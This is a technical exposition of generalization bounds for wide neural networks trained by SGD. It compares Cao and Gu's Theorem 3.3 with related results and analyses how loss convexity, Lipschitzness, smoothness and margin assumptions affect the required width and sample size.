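The reviewer who objected to the width also asked how small the training-loss term becomes for real models. Cao and Gu give a partial answer in an appendix, for a five-layer fully connected network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST. They used projected SGD to approximately minimise the training loss over the reference class, which is a convex problem, for several values of R and m. The minimum loss fell as R increased. They also interpret the curves for different widths as confirming that SGD needs to travel less far in a wider network.

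For the kernel form, Cao and Gu computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) after flipping varying shares of the labels at random. The value rose with the share flipped, and it could exceed 1 when they flipped half, which leaves no information in the labels. When most labels were true, the value was small enough for them to conclude that the bound can predict a good test error. Arora and colleagues had found a similar pattern on MNIST and CIFAR, where their version of the quantity nearly followed the trend of the measured test error as the share of random labels increased.

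These calculations cover only the leading terms. The training-loss curves leave out LR/√n, the term that penalises a large R. The kernel calculation leaves out the factor L = 5 and a logarithmic factor of about 9, which together would multiply the result by more than 40, but it also uses the labels as targets instead of minimising over ỹ, which makes the value larger than necessary. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of 3s and 8s, so the theorem would apply only to networks wider than 10²⁸. The results are good evidence that the kernel quantity responds to label noise in the right way, but they do not certify an error rate for any network trained in practice.

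### Comparison with earlier bounds

Several earlier results also bound the error of a trained network by comparing it with a model linear in fixed random features. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) proves such a bound for SGD on networks of many architectures and depths. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) gives a short proof for two-layer networks. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) studies full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

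The table shows how the requirements depend on the target error ε, with everything else fixed.

| Result | Weights trained | Algorithm | Examples | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely | all layers | SGD on fresh examples | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ |
| Yehudai and Shamir | both of two layers | SGD on fresh examples | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ |
| Arora and colleagues | first of two layers | full-batch gradient descent | ε⁻² | polynomial in n and 1/λ₀ |
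| Cao and Gu, earlier paper | all but the output layer | full-batch gradient descent | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻¹⁴ |
| Cao and Gu, Theorem 3.3 | all layers | one-pass SGD | ε⁻² | ε⁻¹⁴ |

Daniely's proof is the closest forerunner of Theorem 3.3. It also uses online learning, but its comparator changes only the output layer. The network is exactly linear in those weights, so the proof only has to show that the lower layers change slowly enough to leave the features nearly intact. A width of order ε⁻⁴ is therefore enough. Yehudai and Shamir give explicit constants for the hinge loss and an activation, smooth or not, with slope at most 1. To come within 0.1 of a comparator whose output weights have norm at most 1/√m, their theorem requires 640,000 neurons and 400 steps. By comparison, ε⁻¹⁴ is 10¹⁴ at ε = 0.1, before any constants.

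Theorem 3.3 requires more width but allows a larger reference class, with tangent features from every layer. It also covers the usual random initialisation of the output layer. Daniely's main theorems initialise that layer at zero, and the version with random output weights requires separable data and succeeds with probability only 1/4. The results of Daniely and of Yehudai and Shamir guarantee that some iterate is good but do not identify which one.

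All of these widths are large compared with the problems the theorems cover. Daniely measures the size of a learning problem by the number of examples needed to reach 10% error. For a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons, his theorem covers problems that need up to about m^(1/3) examples, while the corresponding number for Theorem 3.3 is of order m^(1/8). With a million neurons, and ignoring constants, these are 100 examples and about 6.

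The regret argument can need far fewer examples than the argument in Cao and Gu's earlier paper, which bounds the gap between training and test error for all weights near the start at once. In rescaled units, that paper's complexity term is LR/√n plus a linearisation error, where R is the distance the trained weights may have travelled. If R can be of order 1/ε, then n must be of order ε⁻⁴ to bring the term down to ε. The iterates in the proof of Theorem 3.3 may also travel a distance of order 1/ε, but this affects only the width. The number of examples depends on the distance to the comparator, which can stay fixed as ε shrinks, so n need only be of order ε⁻². At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, this is 400 examples instead of 160,000.

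The results in both papers by Cao and Gu apply when a certain infinitely wide two-layer ReLU model classifies every example with margin γ. Under this assumption, Theorem 3.3 requires about 4ᴸ/(γ²ε²) examples. This number grows exponentially with depth L because the proof builds a comparator that changes only the output layer, where the guaranteed margin has shrunk to γ/2ᴸ. The improvement from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻² in this setting therefore does not come from the larger reference class.

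Arora and colleagues obtain a bound of √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) for two-layer networks, where H is the kernel matrix for the first layer alone. They show that gradient descent moves the weights by at most about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), and then use Rademacher complexity. Training the second layer as well adds a positive semidefinite matrix to H, so yᵀΘ⁻¹y is never larger than yᵀH⁻¹y. Cao and Gu therefore describe their bound as sharper. This is true of the kernel quantity, but their bound also contains constants and logarithmic factors that could outweigh the gain at realistic sample sizes.

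The main limitation of this approach remains even with a larger set of random features. Yehudai and Shamir consider a single ReLU neuron with d Gaussian inputs, a suitable bias and a weight vector of norm d². They prove that a linear combination of random features can approximate this neuron to within a mean squared error of 1/50 only if the number of features or the size of the coefficients is exponential in d. Their result covers the tangent features of a two-layer network, yet gradient-based methods can learn a single neuron easily. The result concerns squared error, so it does not directly bound the terms in Theorem 3.3. But it shows that a network can learn a function that every reference class of moderate size fits poorly.

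## What convexity, Lipschitzness and smoothness each contribute

The logistic loss is convex, Lipschitz and smooth, so the proof of Theorem 3.3 does not show which of these properties another loss would need. Cao and Gu say they believe that a loss with any of these properties nearly keeps it as a function of the weights. On their poster, they state without qualification that the method applies to general loss functions. We can check each property with the chain rule.

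Let W and W′ be two weight vectors in the near-linear region, with z = y f(W, x) and z′ = y f(W′, x). Let e be the size of the linearisation error between them, and let K be the largest norm of the network's rescaled gradient in the region. K is of order one apart from its dependence on depth.

### Convexity and bounded slopes

The proof of Lemma 4.2 works for any convex loss with the allowance |ℓ′(z)| · e, where e is the linearisation error and ℓ′(z) is the slope of the loss at W. In the regret argument W is always an iterate, so only the slopes at the iterates matter. For the logistic loss, these never exceed 1 in absolute value. The exponential loss, exp(−z), is also convex, but its slope at z = −5 is about −148, so a linearisation error of 0.01 would give an allowance of about 1.48.

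Lipschitzness carries over to the weights with no allowance. The gradient of the loss is y ℓ′(z) ∇f(W, x), so its length is at most ρK if the slope never exceeds ρ. In the regret bound, a bounded slope therefore gives the gradient bound G = ρK and also keeps the allowance below ρe.

### What goes wrong without convexity

Gradient descent can fail even when the loss is Lipschitz and smooth and the model is exactly linear. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth study one neuron that passes w·x through the logistic function s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), with squared loss (y − s(w·x))² and targets between 0 and 1. If we count s as part of the loss, the model w·x is linear in its weights and the linearisation error is zero. The loss is smooth and has a slope of at most 1/2, but it is not convex because it flattens out on both sides.

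A set of n examples with d inputs each can provably produce ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima. Ten examples with two inputs can give 25, and a hundred examples with ten inputs can give ten billion.

Their smallest illustration has a single weight and two examples: x = 10 with target 0.55, and x = 0.7 with target 0.25. The total loss has a local minimum of about 0.064 near w = 0.01 and another of about 0.30 near w = −1.57, behind a barrier of about 0.32. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −1 settles in the worse minimum. If the two examples alternate forever, its average loss stays about 0.12 above that of the comparator w = 0.01, so no regret bound of order √n can hold, even though the comparator is only about 1 away from the start.

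Flat regions can slow gradient descent even without local minima. If the target is 1 and w·x = −10, the loss is close to 1 but its slope is only about 0.0001. With a unit input and η = 0.01, gradient descent on this one example needs about a million steps before the loss falls much. If the loss is convex, its slope is substantial wherever a much lower loss lies nearby, because the tangent-line inequality implies that the slope at a is at least (ℓ(a) − ℓ(b))/|a − b| in size.

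Convexity is sufficient for good behaviour but not always necessary. Auer and colleagues also show that if some weight vector fits every example exactly, the total loss never falls as we move away from it in a straight line, which rules out bad local minima but not flat regions. Their general remedy is a matching loss, which they construct to be convex in w for any increasing, differentiable output function. The matching loss is the squared loss, up to a constant factor, for the identity function, and the entropic loss for the logistic function. The entropic loss is the same as Cao and Gu's logistic loss when the labels are ±1.

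### Smoothness and the kinks of ReLU

To see whether smoothness carries over, split the change in the gradient into two parts:

∇ℓₜ(W′) − ∇ℓₜ(W) = y[ℓ′(z′) − ℓ′(z)] ∇f(W′, x) + y ℓ′(z)[∇f(W′, x) − ∇f(W, x)].

When the weights move from W to W′, the gradient of the loss changes for two reasons. The derivative of ℓ changes, which contributes at most βK²‖W′ − W‖ if ℓ is β-smooth and the network's output is K-Lipschitz in the weights. The network's gradient also changes. In a two-layer network of width m, this contributes at most (ρB/√m)‖W′ − W‖ if ℓ is ρ-Lipschitz and the activation's second derivative is at most B in absolute value. The loss is therefore smooth in the weights with constant βK² + ρB/√m. For tanh, the logistic loss and m = 10,000, the second term is less than 0.008.

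With ReLU, the network's gradient can jump by up to 1/√m when a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. At m = 10,000 the jump can be as large as 0.01, even if the weights move by only 10⁻⁹. The gradient then changes by ten million times the distance moved, so no useful smoothness constant exists. Taken literally, Cao and Gu's claim about smoothness is false for the networks in their theorem.

A weaker version survives. Most arguments use smoothness only to limit how far the loss rises above its tangent, and that limit does carry over:

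ℓₜ(W′) ≤ ℓₜ(W) + ⟨∇ℓₜ(W), W′ − W⟩ + (βK²/2)‖W′ − W‖² + |ℓ′(z)| · e.

The allowance is the same as for convexity. In this sense the loss of a wide ReLU network is almost smooth.

The 1/√n rate doesn't require smoothness in any form, and Yan and colleagues point out that it is the best possible for convex Lipschitz objectives. The hinge loss therefore works in Theorem 3.3, as Cao and Gu say, and it improves some constants. It is at least 1 on every mistake, so the factor 4 on the training loss becomes 1. It is also zero once z reaches 1, whereas the logistic loss only falls to 0.01 at z = 4.6. With the hinge loss, the targets in the kernel form of the bound need multiplying by about 5 instead of 9 when n = 10,000.

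### Faster rates when the comparator's loss is small

Smoothness becomes useful when some comparator fits the data almost perfectly. Suppose ℓ is non-negative and smooth with constant β. For any a and b,

0 ≤ ℓ(b) ≤ ℓ(a) + ℓ′(a)(b − a) + (β/2)(b − a)².

The right-hand side is smallest at b = a − ℓ′(a)/β, where it equals ℓ(a) − ℓ′(a)²/(2β). Hence

ℓ′(a)² ≤ 2β ℓ(a).

A loss with this property is self-bounding, meaning that its slope is small wherever its value is small. The squared loss satisfies the inequality with equality. The hinge loss violates it, since at z = 0.999 the loss is 0.001 and the slope is still −1. Some non-smooth losses also satisfy the inequality, so *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) assumes it directly. The logistic loss satisfies the stronger inequality −ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, which matters for the network width.

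Unlike smoothness, self-bounding holds for ReLU networks without any correction. By the chain rule, the squared norm of the loss gradient is ℓ′(z)²‖∇f‖², which is at most 2Hℓₜ(W) with H = βK². The ReLU's kinks don't affect this bound because it involves the gradient at only one point.

We can now replace the fixed bound G² in the regret proof by 2H times the current loss. For convex losses this gives

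Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(u) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηH Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ).

The algorithm's own loss now appears on both sides. With η = 1/(2H), moving it to the left gives

Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) ≤ 2 Σₜ ℓₜ(u) + 2HD².

If the comparator has zero loss, the algorithm's total loss never exceeds 2HD², however long it runs. In general, let L* be the comparator's mean loss. The best choice of η gives

average regret ≤ 2HD²/n + √(2HD²L*/n).

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) prove this bound for one-pass learning in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, in slightly different notation. The table compares it with DG/√n when D, G and H are all 1.

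| Comparator's mean loss | n = 10,000, Lipschitz | n = 10,000, smooth | n = 1,000,000, Lipschitz | n = 1,000,000, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.001 | 0.00014 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

The conversion gives the same rates for the expected risk, and Freedman's inequality gives a high-probability version for bounded losses. However, the best step size depends on L*, which the user must bound in advance. Orabona notes that if L* is zero, the step size can depend on the self-bounding constant alone.

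Srebro and colleagues prove a similar rate for the predictor that minimises the training loss. Their result includes extra powers of log n and a constant that they bound only by 100,000, so one-pass learning has the better guarantee here.

They also show that a Lipschitz loss without smoothness cannot match this rate in general. Their example, with slightly adjusted constants, has 2n equally likely inputs, each a different coordinate direction. Each input has a target of plus or minus 1/√(2n) with a random sign. A weight vector of length 1 fits all of them exactly. After n examples the learner has seen at most half the signs. On each input whose sign it hasn't seen, its expected absolute error is at least 1/√(2n), so its risk under the absolute loss is at least 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 for n = 10,000. Under the squared loss, predicting 0 everywhere has a risk of only 1/(2n), or 0.00005, because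 squaring shrinks small errors.

The example needs more dimensions than training examples. With d parameters and a Lipschitz loss, bounds of order d/n exist when L* is zero. These bounds don't help for a wide network, where d is the number of weights.

### Why strong convexity is lost

A loss is strongly convex with constant μ if, for all a and b, its value at b is at least (μ/2)(b − a)² above its tangent line at a. The squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with μ = 2. If this property carried over to the weights, the rate would improve to about 1/n even when the data are noisy and L* is not small.

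It does not carry over, even for an exactly linear model. With tangent features φ(x), the second derivative of one example's loss in the direction v is

ℓ″(z) · ⟨φ(x), v⟩²,

which is zero whenever v is perpendicular to φ(x). In a model with a million weights, a single example curves the loss in one direction and leaves it flat in the other 999,999. The average over n examples curves in at most n directions. In a real network, the slight curvature of f itself can also bend the loss downwards in the flat directions.

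The flat directions can matter for prediction, as Srebro and colleagues show with a regression problem whose targets have noise of standard deviation σ. The n inputs are spread evenly over √n/σ coordinate directions, each with a small true value of unknown sign. With n = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, there are 200 directions with about 50 examples each, and the true values are ±0.035. The average of 50 noisy targets has a standard error of 0.071, so the signs are hard to infer from the data. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an expected loss 0.00125 higher than the best weights do, and no method can do much better. This excess is σ/(4√n), so it shrinks like 1/√n even though the loss is strongly convex.

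We can restore strong convexity by adding a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. This changes the algorithm, since every step then also pulls the weights back towards the start.

### Five losses compared

The regret argument requires a convex loss and a bound on its slope. Lipschitzness gives a constant bound, and self-bounding can give one that depends on the loss value.

| Loss | Convex | Lipschitz | Smooth | What breaks | Repair |
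|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | yes | yes | yes | only the conversion, because the loss has no upper limit | apply the conversion to the error count |
| Hinge, max{0, 1 − z} | yes | yes | no | the faster rate for small L* | use the squared hinge, max{0, 1 − z}² |
| Squared, (1 − z)² | yes | no | yes | the gradient bound and the allowance | bound the predictions, or use self-bounding |
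| Exponential, e⁻ᶻ | yes | no | no | the same two, and the faster rate | bound the predictions, or use the logistic loss |
| 0-1, equal to 1 if z ≤ 0 and otherwise 0 | no | no | no | SGD itself, because the slope is zero wherever it exists | train on another loss in the table |

The squared hinge is smooth but not Lipschitz, so it needs the same treatment as the squared loss. Bounding the predictions only partly helps with the exponential loss, because the Lipschitz constant can still be large. If |z| can reach 5, the constant is 148, and the regret bound for D = K = 1 and n = 10,000 is 1.48 per example. The logistic loss is nearly identical to the exponential loss for large positive z and doesn't have this large constant.

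The last repair works because each of the other losses is at least 0.693 on every mistake, so a small average loss guarantees few mistakes.

### Squared loss under one-pass SGD

The slope of the squared loss is 2(z − 1), so a prediction of z = −9 produces a slope of −20. Large errors cause large steps, which can cause larger errors. In a linear model with a feature vector of length 1, a step on one example multiplies its error by 1 − 2η. With η = 1.5 this factor is −2, so each step doubles the size of the error. With a Lipschitz loss, too large a step size can make the weights oscillate, but no step is longer than ηρK.

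We can treat the loss as Lipschitz within the near-linear region, because predictions within distance R of the start differ from their initial values by at most KR. If the network's output starts at zero and K = 1, the loss's slope is at most 2(1 + R), which we can use as the Lipschitz constant. Srebro and colleagues call the resulting bound "very disappointing" because it grows like R². For R = 10 and n = 10,000, the average regret bound is 2 × 10 × 11/100 = 2.2, which is worse than the loss of 1 from always predicting 0. The bound for smooth losses, with H = 2 and L* = 0.25, is 0.14.

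That second figure is for exactly convex losses. For a network we must also control the allowance |ℓ′(z)| · e, and self-bounding does this too. Since |ℓ′(z)| is at most √(2βℓ),

|ℓ′(z)| · e ≤ √(2βℓ) · e ≤ ℓ/4 + 2βe².

The term ℓ/4 joins the algorithm's own loss on the left of the regret bound. Choosing η = 1/(4H) then gives

average running loss ≤ 2L* + 4HD²/n + 4βe²,

where e now stands for the largest linearisation error in the region. Cao and Gu's method therefore does extend to the squared loss, with self-bounding in place of Lipschitzness. The linearisation error enters only as its square, so an error of order 1/√n is small enough for a rate of 1/n when L* is zero.

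The result is less satisfactory for noisy data, because the factor 2 prevents the bound from approaching the noise level. The iterates may also travel further. With β = 2, K = 1 and η = 1/8, the leftover distance term limits the squared distance from the comparator to D² + nL*/4 + ne². For D = 10, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.25, this limit is at least 725, which allows a distance of about 27, and it keeps growing with n. A smaller step size reduces both effects but slows learning. The high-probability conversion also gets weaker. If predictions can reach 10 in size, a single loss can reach 121, which multiplies the Azuma-Hoeffding term by 121.

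In *Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Dinghao Cao (a different person from Yuan Cao of Cao and Gu), Guo and Shi obtain a sharper result for noisy regression with one-pass SGD. They train both layers of a two-layer network with a smooth activation, on inputs of length at most 1 and targets between −1 and 1. They initialise the neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network's output starts at exactly zero.

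Their algorithm differs from plain SGD in two ways. The step size shrinks like t^(−θ), for some θ between 1/2 and 1, and step t also pulls the weights towards their starting values, removing a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the displacement. By step n, an update made at step t has therefore shrunk to about t/n of its original size. Neither schedule depends on the total number of examples, so the algorithm can run on a continuing stream of data.

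The most useful part of the proof shows how to confine the iterates without a bounded slope. For a linear model with displacement V, the update is

V ← (1 − 1/(t + 1)) V − ηₜ⟨φ(x), V⟩ φ(x) + ηₜ y φ(x).

The middle term contains the current prediction, the part of the slope that can become large, but for small step sizes this term can only shorten V, along the direction φ(x). Only the last term can add length, and it adds at most ηₜK because |y| ≤ 1. Summing these additions over t steps gives a bound on the displacement of order t^(1−θ). If we bounded the length of each step separately, we would have to allow for a larger V producing a larger prediction and so a longer step, and the bound would grow exponentially in t^(1−θ).

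In the actual network, linearisation adds two error terms to this update. Both shrink like 1/√m, where m is the width, and Cao and colleagues show by induction that they stay small if m is at least n^(4(1−θ)).

The rest of the proof compares the network with SGD on the linear model with fixed tangent features, and then compares that model with the best possible predictor. It uses neither regret nor online-to-batch conversion. As a counterpart to self-bounding, the variance of each random update is at most a constant times the current risk, which keeps the expected risk of the linear model bounded throughout training.

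In the final bound, with the best θ, the expected risk of the last iterate exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most order n^(−2r/(2r+1)). Here r, which must be greater than 1/2 and at most 1, measures how strongly the target function concentrates on the leading eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. The required width is n^(3+1/(2r+1)).

| Regularity of the target | Excess risk | At n = 10,000 | Width | At n = 10,000 |
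|---|---|---|---|---|
| r just above 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | n^3.5 | 10¹⁴ |
| r = 1 | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 | n^3.33 | 2 × 10¹³ |

The figures leave out constants. At r = 1/2, the target would only need to be representable by a finite displacement of the weights in the infinite-width model. This is essentially the setting of Srebro and colleagues' lower bound, where the rate is again 1/√n. The faster rates for larger r come from the stronger assumption about the target, not from the curvature of the squared loss.

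For r above 1/2, the finite network's kernel must be close to its infinite-width limit, because the assumption about the target refers to that limit. This condition, rather than near-linearity, determines the width. Earlier work by Nitanda and Suzuki, on the average of the iterates, needed a width exponential in the number of steps, but it reached faster rates when the kernel's eigenvalues decay quickly, an assumption that Cao and colleagues do not make.

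## Smaller widths and fewer samples with the logistic loss

To reach an error rate of ε, Theorem 3.3 needs a sample of order 1/ε² and a width of order 1/ε¹⁴. Both can be much smaller if the tangent features separate the two classes with a margin. The improvement comes from the fact that the slope of the logistic loss is never larger than its value, which the proof of Theorem 3.3 does not use.

### A slope no larger than the loss

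Let p = −ℓ′(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ). The logistic loss ℓ(z) equals −ln(1 − p), which is at least p, so

−ℓ′(z) ≤ ℓ(z) for every z.

At z = 4.6, for example, the slope and the loss are both about 0.01 in size. The self-bounding property, which follows from smoothness, only guarantees a slope of at most 0.07 in size at that loss. Because the slope never exceeds 1 in size, its square is also at most the loss.

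Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, put both facts into the regret proof. (They are a different group from Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, who studied AdaGrad.) Let e be the largest linearisation error in the near-linear region and K the largest norm of the rescaled gradient there. Take a comparator u in the region, and let F be its linearisation at the starting weights, which belongs to the tangent reference class. The proof replaces the network by its tangent at wₜ, and then replaces the network at u by F. Each replacement costs at most e. With zₜ = yₜ f(wₜ, xₜ), the convexity of ℓ gives

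⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ ≥ ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓ(yₜF(xₜ)) − 2e|ℓ′(zₜ)| ≥ (1 − 2e) ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓ(yₜF(xₜ)).

Cao and Gu bound the slope by 1 at this point, so the linearisation error remains as a separate term that must shrink like 1/√n. Here the error takes away only a fraction of the loss, a quarter if e = 1/8.

The squared gradient also turns into a fraction of the loss, because ‖gₜ‖² ≤ K²ℓ′(zₜ)² ≤ K²ℓₜ(wₜ). If η is at most 1/(2K²) and e at most 1/8, expanding the squared distance and summing over all steps gives

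η Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) + ‖wₙ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ D² + 2η Σₜ ℓ(yₜF(xₜ)).

Let L* be the mean loss of F on the n examples. The inequality bounds the average running loss by D²/(ηn) + 2L*, which is of order 1/n if L* is. It also bounds the distance travelled. Suppose K = 1, η = 1/2, D = 10, n = 10,000 and L* = 0.001. The average running loss is then at most 0.022, and the last iterate is within √110, or about 10.5, of the comparator. Adding up the step lengths would only bound the distance travelled by 5,000.

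This removes the summed step lengths and the shrinking linearisation error, which together produced the n⁷ in Theorem 3.3. For a ReLU network with R = 1 and constants dropped, an error of 1/8 requires a width of 8⁶, or 262,144, compared with 10¹² for an error of 0.01. In general, the width has to grow like R⁸ and depends on n only through R.

Few other losses allow this. The hinge loss is not even self-bounding. With the squared hinge, the square of the linearisation error remains as a separate term, so a 1/n rate still requires the width to grow like n³. The exponential loss has a slope equal in magnitude to its value, but the slope is unbounded, so its square can exceed the loss.

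### The margin assumption

The argument is useful only if some comparator near the initialisation has almost no loss. As in the kernel form of Theorem 3.3, a margin γ provides one. For n = 10,000, reducing the loss on every example to 1/n, instead of 1/√n, requires R to be about 13/γ. R grows only logarithmically with n, so the width grows only like a power of log n.

Ji and Telgarsky state the margin assumption for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs. They assume a function v that assigns to each possible starting vector w of a neuron a vector v(w) of length at most 1. For almost every example (x, y) from the distribution,

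y · E[⟨v(w), x⟩ · 1{w·x > 0}] ≥ γ,

where w has independent standard Gaussian entries and the indicator 1{w·x > 0} is 1 if the neuron is active on x. Up to the neuron's output sign, v(w) is the direction in which a neuron starting at w should move. Since only half of the neurons are active on any input, γ cannot exceed 1/2.

This definition of the margin is stricter than the earlier one because it limits the displacement of each neuron as well as the total length. A finite training set without parallel inputs always has a positive margin γ₁ under the earlier definition, and Ji and Telgarsky show that γ is then at least γ₁². Since γ₁² can be much smaller than γ₁, they prefer to construct v directly where they can. For instance, if a unit vector β classifies every input correctly with |β·x| ≥ γ₀, setting v(w) = β for every neuron gives γ = γ₀/2.

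In a network of width m, neuron s with starting vector wₛ contributes aₛv(wₛ)/√m to a displacement U of length at most 1. The margin of U on each example is an average of m independent terms. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this margin falls short of γ by at most √(2 ln(n/δ)/m) on all n examples. A width of order ln(n/δ)/γ² is therefore enough for the tangent features at initialisation to separate the examples, but keeping those features useful throughout training requires a larger width.

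### One-pass SGD on a two-layer network

Ji and Telgarsky published their result before Chen and colleagues, and avoid the linearisation error in the regret inequality altogether. Since σ(z) = zσ′(z) for ReLU, a two-layer network with a fixed output layer satisfies

⟨∇f(W, x), W⟩ = f(W, x).

This homogeneity identity is exact at any W. Substituting it into the inner product from the regret proof and using the convexity of ℓ gives, for any comparator W̄,

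⟨∇ℓₜ(Wₜ), Wₜ − W̄⟩ ≥ ℓₜ(Wₜ) − ℓ(yₜ⟨∇f(Wₜ, xₜ), W̄⟩).

The gradient of f has norm at most 1, so for η ≤ 1 the squared-gradient term is at most ηℓₜ(Wₜ). Summing over the steps gives their Lemma 4.2:

η Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ) + ‖Wₙ₊₁ − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W₁ − W̄‖² + 2η Σₜ ℓ(yₜ⟨∇f(Wₜ, xₜ), W̄⟩).

The lemma holds for any width and any weights. The difficulty is now in the last sum, which evaluates the comparator on the network's current features instead of those at initialisation. The network must be wide enough that a comparator chosen at the start still does well on the current features.

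The comparator is W̄ = W₁ + λU. Its output on the current features has three parts. The first is the network's initial output, which is at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)) in size on every example. The second is the effect of flipped neurons on the contribution of the starting weights, which a large enough width limits to λγ/2. The third is the contribution of λU, which is at least 3λγ/4 if few neurons have flipped. Choosing

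λ = 4[√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)]/γ

makes yₜ⟨∇f(Wₜ, xₜ), W̄⟩ at least ln(4/ε). The logistic loss is at most e⁻ᶻ, so the comparator's loss is at most ε/4 at every step.

Few neurons flip if each one moves only a little. A neuron moves by at most S/√m, where S is the sum of η|ℓ′(zₜ)| over all steps. Ji and Telgarsky bound S with an argument from Perceptron analysis. Each update moves the weights by at least (3γ/4)η|ℓ′(zₜ)| in the direction of U, so in total they move at least 3γS/4 in that direction. By Lemma 4.2, the weights stay within √2·λ of the comparator for the first 2λ²/(ηε) steps, and the comparator is at most λ from the initial weights. Hence 3γS/4 is at most (1 + √2)λ, and S is below 4λ/γ.

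Earlier proofs bounded the sum of slopes with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which introduced a factor of the square root of the number of steps. The number of steps is of order 1/ε, so with this factor the width would again depend on a power of 1/ε.

The bound on S assumes that few neurons have flipped, and the bound on flips assumes that S is small. A step-by-step argument like the induction for Theorem 3.3 removes this circularity and shows that no neuron moves more than 4λ/(γ√m).

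With n = 2λ²/(ηε) examples, Lemma 4.2 bounds the average running loss by ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. To convert this into a bound on unseen data, Ji and Telgarsky use the slope |ℓ′(z)| instead of the loss. The slope lies between 0 and 1 and is at least 1/2 on every mistake, so the error rate is at most twice the expected slope. A martingale version of Bernstein's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the iterates' expected slopes is at most four times the sum of the observed slopes plus 4 ln(1/δ). The average error rate is then at most 10ε.

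Theorem 4.1 absorbs the factor 10 into ε. For a constant step size, a width of order

(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/ε)²)/γ⁸

and a sample of order 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithmic factors, the average error rate of the iterates is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the target error roughly doubles the sample, where Theorem 3.3 needs four times as many examples.

### How large a polylogarithmic width is

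A width that grows only like a power of a logarithm can still be very large. Ji and Telgarsky give explicit constants in Theorem 2.2, for gradient descent on a fixed training set. The required width is

M = 4096λ²/γ⁶,

with λ as above. The number 4096 is 64²: it comes from the condition √m ≥ 64λ/γ³, which limits the effect of flipped neurons on the starting weights. Since λ is itself proportional to 1/γ, the total dependence is 1/γ⁸.

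For a margin of γ = 0.1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a target average training loss of ε = 0.1, λ is about 356 and M is about 5.2 × 10¹⁴. The table varies γ and ε.

| Margin γ | Width for ε = 0.1 | Width for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the largest possible | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.01 | 5.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ |

Dividing the target ε by 100 multiplies the width by only 2.3, whereas a width of order ε⁻¹⁴ would grow by a factor of 10²⁸. But halving the margin multiplies the width by 256. Even the easiest possible data would need more than a billion neurons in a single layer.

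The SGD proof uses the same formula, with n replaced by an upper limit on the number of examples. Because of the factor 10, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% requires ε = 0.01. At γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, this takes about 51 million examples and a width of about 10¹⁵, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 80%. The theorem shows how the requirements grow, but no practical two-layer network meets them.

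### Deep networks

The homogeneity identity does not hold for a deep network with all layers trained. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, so ⟨∇f(W, x), W⟩ equals L · f(W, x), and the convexity step fails. Chen and colleagues therefore use the linearisation bound of Cao and Gu, Lemma 4.1, with a constant error.

In rescaled units, the iterates and the comparator lie within a distance of order √L · R from initialisation. The linearisation error over that distance is of order L^(11/3) R^(4/3) m^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. A width of order L²²R⁸ makes this error smaller than 1/8.

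Their Theorem 3.5 makes no assumption about a margin. Let ε_ref be the lowest mean loss that any function in the tangent reference class of radius R achieves on the n training examples. If the width is at least a polynomial in R and L times log(n/δ)^(4/3), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error rate of the iterates ≤ 8L²R²/n + 8 log(2/δ)/n + 24 ε_ref.

The 24 is the product of 3 from the regret inequality, 4 from the martingale inequality, and 2 from converting slopes to mistakes. The constants 8 and 24 also depend on setting the unspecified constant in the step size to 1. If that constant has to be smaller, the first term and part of the last grow in proportion.

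The step size is of order 1/m times the smaller of 1/L and LR²/(n ε_ref), which is 1/(Lm) when ε_ref is at most L²R²/n. Otherwise the step size depends on the whole training set, as in Corollary 3.10, and needs the same fix.

For L = 5 and R = 10, the first term is 2 at n = 10,000 and 0.02 at n = 1,000,000. The corresponding term in Theorem 3.3, LR/√n, is 0.5 and 0.05 at the same values of n, leaving out its larger constant. Without that constant, the new term is smaller once n exceeds 160,000.

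The factor 24 makes the bound useful only for data that the reference class fits almost perfectly. If ε_ref is above 1/48 (about 0.021), the bound exceeds one half however many examples there are. With 3% label noise, where no predictor has a risk below 0.135, the last term is about 3.2 unless the class fits the noise. The corresponding term in Theorem 3.3 is 0.19 when its constant is tightened to 1.44.

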